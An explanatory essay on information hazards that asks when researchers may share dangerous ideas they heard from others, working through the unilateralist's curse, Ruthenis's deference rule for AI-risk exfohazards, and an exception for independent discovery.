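# When researchers may share an information hazard that someone else told them about

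## What an information hazard is, and what it means to learn of one secondhand

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread, or even the possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." This is the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Examples include the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Biologists who work on security use the same definition. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) starts from it and advises people who produce risky results to try to foresee the danger before running the experiment, ask how far the result would help good and bad actors, and release it in the way that helps bad actors least.

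But only one or a few people make a given discovery. Everyone else who knows about it learned it from someone else, and what they may do with it is a separate problem.

Bostrom's definition leaves out false information, however much damage it does. It counts possible harm to anyone, and one of his examples is a job applicant who loses because a rival knew more. He sets aside rightful harm, as when the police learn where a criminal is and arrest him, but adds that the hazard still exists from the criminal's point of view. So correctly calling something an information hazard doesn't show that anyone should keep quiet about it. Bostrom thinks the best response in many cases is to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm.

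He also distinguishes hazards by how much a speaker must disclose to cause harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the viral sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction in a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public, so "everyone knows that" doesn't show that repeating it is safe. Someone who wants to do damage has a vast number of possible methods to search through, and a warning about the most potent one shortens the search.

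### Harm to the knower and harm to everyone else

Some information harms the person who learns it. A mild example is learning a film's ending before seeing it. Bostrom gives a grim example from 1932, when Stalin's wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, apparently killed herself and officials attributed her death to appendicitis. The people who had found her body knew this was false, and that knowledge alone put them in grave danger. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in an allegedly unrelated trial.

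A weapon blueprint, by contrast, doesn't harm its owner and might make him rich. It endangers other people, and the danger grows with each person who learns the design.

In casual use the short form "infohazard" came to cover both, and in 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, complained about this in a short post. He imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing the method wouldn't hurt the average person, and might even benefit them, but society would rather nobody knew it than everybody did. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for things that a person would ask not to hear, and he leaned towards "sociohazard" for the rest. A commenter suggested "outfohazard", a pun on *in* and *out*. Yudkowsky liked that better, but said his mind kept turning it into "exfohazard", so he chose that instead. Several readers objected that Bostrom's term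 came first and that people understood it well enough. One of them noted about six months later that most people still used "infohazard" in the old way.

Some people who worry about AI did adopt the new word. *Can knowledge hurt you*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it as a synonym for "external information hazards". That is the term Anders Sandberg, who has written with Bostrom, uses for information that would let someone do harm, whether through malice or incompetence.

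An exfohazard is information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous once many people know it. Unlike someone who has just heard the end of a film, a person who learns an exfohazard feels no harm and may have something to gain by talking, so self-interest gives him no reason to be careful.

### Four ways of coming to know

The first is discovery. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, and he realised that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), he at first vowed to tell no one. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments, and some of them may well have made the same vow. When war broke out he changed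 his mind, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project.

Rotblat's colleagues learned of the hazard secondhand, from him. Telling someone involves a choice that discovery doesn't. He chose whom to tell and when, and he could have asked them to agree to conditions first.

Someone who is overheard doesn't choose who learns the information. Bostrom mentions, in another context, a badly designed email program that makes it easy to accidentally send a reply to everyone in one's address book. Suppose such a reply contains dangerous information and reaches two hundred people. The sender didn't choose them, didn't trust them with the information, and had no chance to set terms. Anything they owe the sender would have to come from the danger of the information, because the sender never confided in them.

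The last way is inference from hints, which is the hardest to classify. Bostrom's father used to miss important football matches because of work, and he avoided the news so that he could enjoy the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched live, could never resist alluding to the result, and the father guessed the winner every time. It is unclear whether this counts as telling him, because the grandfather never stated the result and the father did some of the reasoning himself, but needed the hints to do it.

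When more is at stake, very small hints can be dangerous. Merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. Concealment is a hint too, since someone who notices that others are hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples in which even disapproval was a hint. When the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop its own. Al-Qaeda began its bioterror programme after seeing how much American officials feared one.

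Some cases fall between discovery and inference. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and printed it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. They broke no confidence, since no government had confided in them, but they overrode the decisions of all four.

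### Alice and Bob

Suppose a researcher, Alice, finds a method that makes it much cheaper to train AI systems. Training is the stage at which a system learns from data, and its cost limits who can build large systems. Alice thinks the method is dangerous because, if it gets out, many more groups will be able to build powerful systems, including groups that take no precautions. She wants a second opinion, so she tells Bob, who works on related problems.

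Bob thinks the method is trivial. He has been working along the same lines and is fairly sure he would soon have found it himself. He would like to mention it in an article he is writing. Alice didn't ask him to promise secrecy and he didn't do so, so any reason he has to leave the method out must be something other than a promise.

Alice is the originator, the person who first discovered the hazard in this chain of telling. She is also the teller, because she passed it to Bob, the recipient. The originator and the teller can be different people. If Bob repeats the method to Carol, he becomes a teller too, and Carol is the recipient. Alice is still the originator, though she may never learn that Carol exists. A researcher in another city may also have found the same method and told two friends, which would create a second chain with its own originator. Nobody in either chain need know about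 the other.

### Why telling is unlike most decisions

If Bob keeps quiet today, he can still publish next month, but he can't undo publication. He can delete a post describing the method, but the people who read it will still know, and he can't find out whom they told. Rotblat had the same problem on a larger scale. He left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, after he came to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The project lost one physicist, but his colleagues still knew what he had told them.

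Silence does have drawbacks while it lasts. In 2013 a research group reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and they persuaded a journal to print their papers without the genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When some of those laboratories did receive samples of the organism, their tests contradicted the finding about the antitoxins, so the caution had probably delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked. People were able to correct that mistake by sharing the samples. If the group had published the sequence and the toxin had proved as dangerous as they feared, they would have had no comparable way to correct it.

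Disclosure is also peculiar because one person can do it alone, while keeping a secret requires the cooperation of everyone who holds it. Kevin Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, writes of biology that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist to irretrievably release" such a hazard. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine a group of HIV researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think that publication is too risky. One disagrees, mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are everywhere. He is well-meaning and as sensible as his colleagues, but he weighed the same considerations and reached the opposite conclusion.

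They turn this into a small piece of mathematics. Let *N* people each be able to release some information, and let *V* be the true value of releasing it, which is negative if release does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*. Each person forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and releases the information if the estimate comes out above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*, then one person correctly stays silent with probability *F*(−*V*). All *N* stay silent with probability *F*(−*V*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one of them wrongly speaks is therefore

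1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If *V* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error of judgment. One person alone then speaks wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person speaks wrongly is 29% in a group of two, about 50% in a group of four, and 82% in a group of ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the most optimistic estimate tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

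When Alice tells Bob, she raises *N* from one to two. That follows from the model and doesn't depend on anything about Bob's character.

The percentages assume independent errors, but two researchers who read the same papers and talk to each other will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figures are lower. The percentages also assume that release is harmful. If release would do good, having more people who can release the information is an advantage, because it makes release more likely. The model therefore doesn't show that Alice is right, but it does show that Bob's confidence alone is weak evidence, since anyone who releases something harmful will have felt sure enough to do it.

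### What Bob means by "trivial"

Bob could mean that the method makes little difference, or that it makes a difference but anyone competent already knows the method or soon will. The botulinum case shows that a recipient who doubts the danger can be right, and that it may take outsiders to find this out.

The second meaning is less reliable than it sounds. In 2018 a team published its method for assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Esvelt concedes that people familiar with the field already knew this was feasible. But most people would never have made the connection without the news coverage. Lewis and colleagues add that sharing an easy discovery does little harm if the only likely misusers are a few very capable ones, because they already have it or will find it unaided. If there are many less capable ones, most of them may never be able to take even an easy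 step. Bob is an expert, so the fact that he finds the method obvious is little evidence that they would.

None of this settles whether Bob or Alice is right, and neither does Bostrom's definition, because they disagree about whether it applies. The rule "Do not spread information hazards" doesn't help Bob, because he doesn't believe he has one. A rule he could follow has to specify whose judgment counts. In 2023, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, proposed a rule under which the teller's judgment counts.

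May Bob share the method if he thinks Alice is mistaken? Does it matter that he would have found it without her? If he has to stay silent, for how long, and who can release him?

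## The rule: do not pass on what the person who told you thinks dangerous

*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that alignment researchers should not pass on an idea if the person who told them fears it is an exfohazard, meaning information that is dangerous to spread. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and they sometimes tell each other about ideas that would also help someone build more powerful AI. Under this deference rule, the listener should keep quiet even if they are sure the other person is mistaken, for example because they think the idea is wrong, irrelevant or already known to everyone. They should not share it even to publish a refutation. The rule makes an exception for people who already knew the idea or later find it through their own research.

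### The argument for deferring

Researchers disagree about how AI could become dangerous, and therefore about which information is worth hiding. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, holds that basically every idea about AI is potentially an exfohazard, partly because many more people, with far more resources, are trying to build superintelligence than are trying to make it safe. By contrast, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* comes from a researcher who was encouraging ARC Evals, a team that tests what AI systems can do, to publish more because, in their view, this kind of information makes society much better at handling the risks. Two people with these views could disagree about whether to publish the same finding.

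Nobody knows who is right. Ruthenis assumes that somebody's view is roughly correct but unconvincing to almost everyone else. He expects most readers to think the correct view is their own, and admits that he thought the same about his.

Suppose that everyone repeats whatever looks harmless to them. If Alice is right that a method is dangerous, most of the people she tells will still find her worry silly and repeat the method freely, so the real hazard gets out. Alice may expect this and tell only people who already agree with her. If everyone does that, nobody hears from anyone outside their own circle, and people with mistaken views lose a good chance of finding out that they are wrong.

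Under the deference rule, Alice can talk to Bob without first convincing him that her view of AI is correct.

### Leaks, closed circles and other possibilities

Ruthenis presents leaks and closed circles as the only alternatives to the rule. That is too simple.

Alice could ask Bob for a promise of silence before she tells him anything. Conjecture, an alignment research company, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) partly to make such agreements easier. If two organisations have similar policies, their staff can agree in advance what each side may repeat and to whom, and then speak more freely. A promise gets Alice the same silence as the deference rule, without the whole field having to accept a norm. But Bob has to promise before he knows what he is promising to hide, and in many conversations the idea comes out before anyone thinks to ask, as it did with Alice and Bob.

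Alice could also tell Bob less. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists sharing only part of the information, or sharing it with only some people, among the options between publication and silence. For example, Alice could describe how much cheaper training became and leave out how she did it. Bob then couldn't leak the method, but he couldn't check it either. The general idea may also be enough for a capable developer to work out the rest. Telling fewer people helps only if they keep quiet, so they still need some rule about what they may do with the information.

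*Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses something much like Ruthenis's closed circles, but larger, for people who think of new ways AI could cause harm. Anything they write on the public internet may end up in the data used to train later AI systems, so they could instead write privately to the few people in a position to act. The drawbacks the post gives are that researchers outside the major organisations would find it harder to work on the most serious risks, and public forums would become less useful for pooling information.

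Finally, Bob could take Alice's worry as evidence. If he thinks she is as good a judge as he is and reached her opinion independently, her opinion should roughly cancel his, leaving him about as unsure as he was before either of them looked at the method. A recipient who reasons this way won't repeat everything that looks harmless at first sight. Ruthenis would presumably answer that Bob doesn't think Alice is as good a judge, because he thinks her whole picture of AI risk is wrong.

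So it is better to think of a trade-off. The more freely recipients repeat what they hear, the more hazards leak and the fewer people talk outside their own circle. The deference rule would still reduce both problems, so the argument works in this weaker form too, but its strength depends on how much the rule reduces them.

### Whose opinion binds the recipient

The title of the post refers to "others'" models, and one commenter took this to mean anybody's. In the commenter's example (names changed), Alice tells Bob about her research and doesn't mind if he discusses it, but Dan, who had nothing to do with the conversation, thinks her research is dangerous. The commenter asks whether Bob now has to keep quiet because of Dan.

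The commenter called that a terrible policy and asked how it could work when some people think that "everything under the sun" is exfohazardous. Leake's view comes close to that. If anyone's worry were enough to bind everyone, hers could stop nearly all public discussion of AI research.

Another commenter pointed out that the post's exception mentions researchers "telling you of it". Alice is the one who told you, so only her view counts. Ruthenis confirmed this and said he had missed the ambiguity despite rephrasing his summary several times to avoid any. The critic was happy to endorse the rule on that reading.

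Bob may therefore discuss Alice's research whatever Dan thinks, though he may still want to ask Dan why he is worried.

This leaves a gap when the information travels further. Suppose Bob breaks the rule by telling Carol about the training method, and says it's harmless. If Carol's duty depends only on what the person who told her thinks, and she heard about the method only from Bob, she is free to publish it. Bob's one violation has then freed everyone after him. To close the gap, Bob would have to pass on Alice's warning along with the method, and Carol would have to defer to Alice, whom she has never met. Ruthenis doesn't discuss this case, but his argument seems to require both, because Alice would be foolish to confide in Bob if his friends could publish what he couldn't.

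### How this differs from keeping an ordinary secret

Several readers wondered whether the rule was new. One called it good and "pretty standard" for any secret. The critic who had asked about the uninvolved third party said he already wouldn't share something if the person who told him had asked him not to, and that this had nothing to do with AI.

Ruthenis replied that a dangerous idea often doesn't look like a secret. Suppose Alice tells Bob an ordinary secret, that she is ill. The information is sensitive because she would be uncomfortable if other people knew. In a sense the secret belongs to her, and Bob understands that he needs her permission to repeat it. It would make no sense for him to investigate and conclude that her illness isn't really private.

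With the training method, Bob can sensibly question the need for secrecy, because Alice's statement that the method is dangerous is a claim about the world. He may have good reasons to think she is wrong, and conclude that there is nothing to keep secret. Ruthenis adds that people may also feel justified in breaking this kind of confidence because the stakes are so high. If Bob believes that discussing the method would improve national policy on AI, hurting Alice's feelings may seem minor by comparison.

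This is a good reason to state the rule explicitly, but it doesn't show that the rule rests on anything other than confidentiality. A doctor who thinks a patient's embarrassment is irrational still doesn't repeat what the patient said. One could likewise tell Bob that Alice trusted him and that it doesn't matter whether her reasons were good.

The deference rule differs from ordinary confidentiality in two ways. First, people usually owe confidentiality because someone asked for it or because the setting makes it obvious, as in a doctor's surgery. Alice didn't ask, and the setting didn't make it obvious, but the rule still applies because Bob knows she thinks the method dangerous. Second, a stranger could discover her training method by experiment and owe her nothing, whereas nobody could discover her illness that way. The exception for independent discovery therefore matters much more here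 than it would for a personal secret.

### How much the rule reduces the risk

The unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of the benefit. Write *p* for the chance that one person wrongly judges a hazard safe to release. With *n* people making independent errors, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose thirteen people know about a hazard. Three discovered it independently, and each of the other ten heard about it from one of them. Each person has a probability *p* of 5% of wrongly deciding to release it. If all thirteen decide for themselves, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^13, or 48.7%. If the ten recipients defer to the discoverers who told them, only three people decide, and the chance is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14.3%.

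The difference grows with the number of people told. With a hundred recipients instead of ten, the chance of a deliberate release is 99.5% if everyone decides for themselves, but stays at 14.3% if only the discoverers decide. The deference rule keeps this risk from rising each time a discoverer tells someone, though it doesn't improve the discoverers' own judgment.

The rule matters because telling people is how a discoverer finds out that she is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call sharing data and reasoning a first line of defence against the unilateralist's curse, but note that with an information hazard, sharing may be what people disagree about. Alice can't ask ten colleagues whether her method is safe to reveal without revealing it to them. Esvelt complains that the incentives in science already discourage researchers from getting early advice. If Alice's colleagues won't pass on what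 she thinks is dangerous, she can ask for advice at much less risk.

The rule also works if a few people break it. Suppose one in ten of the recipients who wrongly think the hazard safe ignores the rule and releases it. Each recipient then has a 0.5% chance of releasing it, compared with 5% without the rule. The total chance of release is 18.5%, only slightly higher than the 14.3% if everyone obeyed.

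All of these figures hold only if people's errors are independent. Suppose instead that nine hazards out of ten are obvious to everyone, and half of the people who see the tenth misjudge it. Each person is still wrong 5% of the time on average, but now people tend to be wrong about the same hazards.

| | Everyone decides | Only the three discoverers decide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 recipients, independent errors | 48.7% | 14.3% |
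| 100 recipients, independent errors | 99.5% | 14.3% |
| 10 recipients, shared errors | 10.0% | 8.8% |

The rule hardly helps when errors are shared in this way, because nearly all of the hazards that a recipient would have released are ones a discoverer would probably have thought safe too.

But Ruthenis thinks that people within a circle make similar mistakes and that people in different circles make different ones. A comment under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post criticising the idea of the curse, gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru. Their agreement is little more evidence than the guru's opinion alone. Similarly, ten recipients who learned to think about AI from the same few people may in effect be making a single judgment. If Alice's circle can see a danger and Bob's circle can't, everyone in Bob's circle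 will wrongly think that it is safe to publish, so *p* is close to 100% for them and telling one of them is about as risky as telling all ten. The deference rule then removes almost all the risk of telling them.

The rule helps most when discoverers and recipients have different blind spots, which is the case Ruthenis wrote it for, and helps little when they have the same ones.

### Could people avoid the problem by being more careful?

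The formula describes people who act on their own opinion and don't think about why everyone else is staying silent. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a more sophisticated person should notice that his decision matters only if nobody else releases the information, in which case the others probably think releasing it is a bad idea. He should therefore require a more favourable estimate before he releases it. In one version of the model, in which the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, he should release it only if his estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people and above 1 when there are four.

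*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* works through this reasoning in more detail. Suppose a risky paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each of *n* people gets an independent impression of it that is correct with probability *r*. Bob has a favourable impression. If the others publish whenever their impression is favourable, their silence tells him that all *n* − 1 of them had an unfavourable one. His impression cancels one of theirs, which leaves *n* − 2 against publication. The chance that the paper is good is then

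1 / (1 + (*r* / (1 − *r*))^(*n* − 2)).

With three people who are each right 75% of the time, this comes to 25%, so Bob shouldn't publish.

But the others can reason the same way. If they all decide to stay silent whatever they think of the paper, Bob learns nothing from their silence, so he goes back to trusting his own impression and publishes. The post's solution is to randomise. In a group of fifteen who are each right 75% of the time, a person with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. That lowers the chance that someone publishes a bad paper from about 99% to about 43%. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

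This makes the curse less inevitable than the simple formula implies, but it doesn't help Bob much. He needs to know how many people Alice told and how reliable they are to do the calculation, and he would have to find them all to hold a vote. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can manage the calculation, and a reader of the *Rational unilateralists* post noted that it fails anyway if people's errors aren't independent.

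A simple rule about who decides requires much less. Bostrom and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly example, in which the tallest person able to act decides and everyone else goes along. This rule offers no protection if the tallest person has bad judgment, but it removes the tendency for the most optimistic person to decide. In their simulation with five people, it performs nearly as well as the sophisticated calculation.

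Under the deference rule, as under the tallest-decides rule, each recipient leaves the decision to someone else. But the deference rule favours silence more, because it chooses Alice on the grounds that she thinks disclosure is unsafe, while height has nothing to do with whether someone thinks it is safe.

Whether that is a good thing depends on what happens after a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often make individual caution unnecessary. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage of development, because several later stages exist to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention mainly in rare disasters, areas with little regulation, and new technologies,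 where society has no such protection. He put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups. Bob's article has no later stage that could catch his mistake, so the case for extra caution applies to him if the method really could contribute to a disaster. The case is much weaker if the worst likely result is that a rival company saves some money.

### Leaks by people who meant to keep quiet

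The deference rule only affects people who are deciding whether to share something, so it doesn't prevent accidental leaks, such as when a recipient leaves a document open on a train.

Conjecture designed its policy mainly to prevent accidents of this kind, and left protection against spies to later policies. It argued that "trust does not scale". If each person in a group of thirty has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's dangerous secrets, the chance that all thirty do is 74%. That falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. Conjecture concluded that a secret shared with the whole company would leak, so it allowed staff to discuss its most sensitive projects only with named people.

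The arithmetic is the same as before, since 0.95^30 is 21%, but people fail for a different reason. A rule that takes the decision away from the recipient can stop him if he misjudges the danger, but it doesn't help if he forgets that something is secret, because he already intends to follow the rule.

Accidental leaks add to the risk of deliberate release. In the example with thirteen people, if all the recipients defer but everyone, including the discoverers, has a 1% chance of letting something slip, the chance of release rises from 14.3% to 24.8%. With a hundred recipients it is 69.5%. Ruthenis says that under his rule, telling someone a hazard doesn't make that person more likely to spread it. This is true of deliberate sharing but not of accidents, so Alice still has a reason to tell ten people rather than a hundred.

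Accidental leaks may also be more likely than they seem, because people can give away an idea without describing it. Conjecture counts it as a leak if outsiders merely learn that the company is interested in using a published technique to train AI systems faster, because that interest draws attention to the technique. By that standard, Bob could leak Alice's method by telling a friend which old papers he has been rereading.

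Conjecture also notes that secrets are harder to keep for a long time and when there are many of them. Both make the deference rule harder to follow. Over several years Bob may collect dozens of ideas from people whose worries he doesn't share, and he will have to remember each idea and who told him. He will probably be less careful with a secret he thinks is silly than with one that frightens him.

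If he does talk, there may be little anyone can do. Conjecture could dismiss an employee who leaked on purpose, but it relied mostly on the threat to people's reputations to prevent leaks between organisations, which it thought sufficient because the field was small. That threat is weaker against someone who can say he honestly forgot.

### When the cautious person is wrong

So far we have assumed that the information is dangerous. If it is useful and harmless, the mistake to worry about is someone stopping it from being shared.

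Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. In their example from Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess does not, so he has to stay. When a plan needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person decides, just as the most optimistic person decides when anyone can act alone. The title of Davis (2020), *The heckler’s veto is also subject to the unilateralist’s curse*, makes the same point about people who try to stop others from speaking.

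Counting only the teller's opinion makes it much less likely that a harmless idea will be suppressed. Suppose thirteen people know about a harmless idea, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If any of them could silence all the others, there would be a 48.7% chance that someone did. If Alice alone discovered it and the other twelve defer to her, there is a 5% chance that she wrongly blocks it. If three people discovered it independently, one over-cautious discoverer can't stop the other two from publishing.

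But 5% is probably much too low. If Ruthenis is right that most researchers have mistaken views about AI risk, then many of their warnings will be mistaken too. Suppose ten circles of researchers each have one idea they consider dangerous, and only one of the ten ideas is. People who follow the deference rule will keep all ten secret to contain that one. If the harmless ideas would each do the same amount of good in public, this is worthwhile only if the dangerous idea would do more than nine times as much harm as one harmless idea would do good. That is easily true if the danger is human extinction, but it may not be if the danger is that AI progress speeds up by a week. Ruthenis's argument needs this comparison, but he doesn't make it.

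Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not have been better off if people had always avoided acting alone against the views of their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so he would have stayed silent if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that strong pressure to conform may have held people back in the past, and that this pressure is now weaker in science, where researchers win prizes for being original and being first.

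*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives more weight to the historical record. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of improving on existing ideas still hold people back, and that a general principle of conformity would hold them back further. It says that people who want caution should argue from specific harms instead. The post accepts that weapons technology needs special care, but says that its potential harm is widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem.

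That last claim doesn't fit Bob, who means well and would publish because he doesn't understand or accept the harm that Alice sees. The demand for specific harms is fairer. As Ruthenis states the rule, Bob has to keep quiet even if Alice gives no reason for thinking her method is dangerous.

Bob doesn't have to agree with Alice. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this kind of norm as "comply in action, defy in thought", and a commenter on the critical post independently suggested a similar rule, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Bob can tell Alice that the method is trivial, show her his own work and try to change her mind. He can put the method in his article only if she changes her mind or he can say that he didn't get it from her.

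## The exception for what you already knew or found yourself

In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, Ruthenis shows that the deference rule needs an exception with the example of a stranger who stops Bob in the street and warns him never to talk about birds, because birds are an exfohazard. The stranger has told Bob about birds and sincerely thinks the topic is dangerous, so without an exception Bob could never mention birds again.

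Ruthenis therefore lets a recipient share information if their knowledge of it "isn’t exclusively caused by other alignment researchers telling you of it". Bob can speak if he already knew the information, or if his own research later leads him to it. He has known about birds since childhood, so he can ignore the stranger. The exception doesn't yet cover Alice's training method, because he knows about it only from her.

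People may sincerely warn others about an idea that is already known. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), an essay about the alignment community, reports that people who think they have had a dangerous idea rarely search the literature properly to see whether someone has already found and tested it. They often don't test it themselves either, so they never learn whether it works. If Alice's method appeared in a paper three years ago and Bob has read the paper, he is free to discuss the method and can help Alice by showing her the paper. If he hasn't read it, the rule keeps him quiet about something that anyone could look up, at least until one of them finds the paper.

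### Why telling Bob should add no risk

Ruthenis argues that if the rule includes this exception, telling people about a hazard doesn't make them more likely to spread it. Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of finding Alice's method on his own and, independently, a 30% chance of being willing to share it if he knew it and no rule stopped him.

| | Chance that Bob shares the method |
|---|---|
| Alice never tells him | 10% × 30% = 3% |
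| Alice tells him and he follows the rule | 10% × 30% = 3% |
| Alice tells him and there is no rule | 30% |

Under the rule, Bob stays silent in the 90% of cases in which he doesn't find the method himself. In the other 10%, he is as free to share it as if he had never met Alice. The rule makes the most difference for ideas that Bob is unlikely to find. Without the rule, telling him multiplies the risk by ten here, but would only double it if he had a 50% chance of finding the method.

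The first two rows match even if Bob's chance of finding the method and his chance of then sharing it aren't independent. People who would find the method might also be keener to publish, so Bob might share it 60% of the time after finding it, and both rows would come to 6%. But the rows match only if hearing from Alice changes neither Bob's chance of finding the method nor his willingness to share it. Her warning might make him more careful. If it halves his willingness to share, telling him cuts the risk from 3% to 1.5%. Knowing the answer might also steer his research towards it without his noticing, as Ruthenis admits in a footnote. If that doubles his chance of finding the method "himself", the risk rises from 3% to 6%.

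The same footnote mentions another gap: Bob can use the method without telling anyone. If it makes training much cheaper, he could train a more powerful AI system without breaking any rule about sharing. Ruthenis says only that such a recipient is "mostly" safe to tell. If Alice is worried about what Bob himself might build, she needs a separate promise from him about that.

The arithmetic also holds only if Bob has actually found the method, not if he merely would have found it eventually. Suppose his 10% chance of finding it is spread evenly over five years, at 2% a year. If Alice never tells him, the chance that he has shared it by the end of the first year is about 2% × 30%, or 0.6%. Now suppose that she tells him, and that he may share it at once if he would have found it at any time in the five years. Even if he could judge this perfectly, there would be a 3% chance of release on the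 first day. The total chance over five years is still 3%, but the release may come years earlier, leaving people less time to prepare.

He also can't judge perfectly whether he would have found the information himself, because things often look easy to find once someone has explained them. If half of the people in his position feel sure they would have found it, and they are as willing to share as anyone else, the chance of release is 50% × 30%, or 15%. That is five times the risk if Alice had said nothing. One commenter suggested that Bob stay silent only for as long as his own discovery would have taken, but even under that compromise he could not speak today.

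### Hard cases

Another comment in the same discussion restated the whole rule. Suppose you wouldn't have known some information *X* before time *t* if nobody who thinks *X* dangerous had told you about it. Then you must not tell anyone *X* before *t*. Under this version, what Bob may share depends on what he would have known otherwise, rather than on what caused his knowledge. The two tests usually give the same result, but not always.

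Suppose Alice tells Bob the method on Monday, and a journal he always reads prints it on Friday. If he reads the article, he has a second source and is free to share the method under either version of the rule. But he might skip the article because he already knows the method. His knowledge would then still come entirely from Alice, so the original wording would require him to stay silent indefinitely. Under the restated rule he is free on Friday, because he would have read the article if she hadn't told him. This is better, since Alice is no worse off than if she had never told him. The original wording also has the silly result that Bob could free himself by reading an article he has no need to read.

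The original wording goes wrong in the other direction if the method combines two techniques, and Bob worked out the first himself but learned the second from Alice. His knowledge of the whole method isn't *exclusively* caused by her, so the exception, read literally, would let him publish both techniques. The restated rule wouldn't, because without her he would know only the first. Ruthenis surely doesn't intend the literal result, which would make it riskier to confide in someone the closer he was to the answer. The natural solution is to treat each technique separately, so that Bob can publish the first but not the second.

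Even that isn't enough if Bob knew both techniques and Alice told him only that they work well together, because the connection is also information he got from her. Connections can be surprisingly hard to see. In the late 1930s, French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions didn't take full account of the further fissions that neutrons from one fission could cause. Federal judge Warren wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a ruling on nuclear secrecy, that about a year passed before any nuclear physicist noticed the mistake. American secrecy rules also cover connections, allowing officials to classify a statement that combines two or more unclassified facts in a particular way (eCFR).

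Bob might also have known the fact but not that it was dangerous. Suppose he read about the method years ago and thought nothing of it, and Alice now tells him that it cuts the cost of training a large system by 90%. The exception covers the method, which he already knew, but not the news that it works so well, which is the part a rival company would most like to have. Conjecture would agree, since its policy treats even an interest in a published technique as something to hide. Similarly, the American regulations forbid people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming that an apparent secret in a newspaper is accurate, because their comment could do more damage than the article did.

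Bob could ask himself whether he would have said the same thing to the same people before he spoke to Alice. If he had already planned to mention the method in a list of older work, he can still do so. But if he now wants to write a whole article about it, he is probably passing on what she told him.

Finally, two people might tell Bob the same thing on different terms. Alice asks him never to publish the method. A month later Erin, who found it independently and also thinks it dangerous, asks him to wait until March to publish it. Under the original wording, he still knows the method only because alignment researchers told him, so the exception doesn't apply. But the wording doesn't settle whose terms he should follow.

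The restated rule gives an absurd result if Bob applies it to Alice and Erin separately. If he imagines only that Alice hadn't told him, he would still have heard from Erin, so Alice's claim on him seems to lapse. Erin's claim seems to lapse for the same reason, which would leave him freer to share after two warnings than after one. He therefore has to imagine that neither of them told him. This keeps him silent, but it doesn't settle whether "never" or "March" applies.

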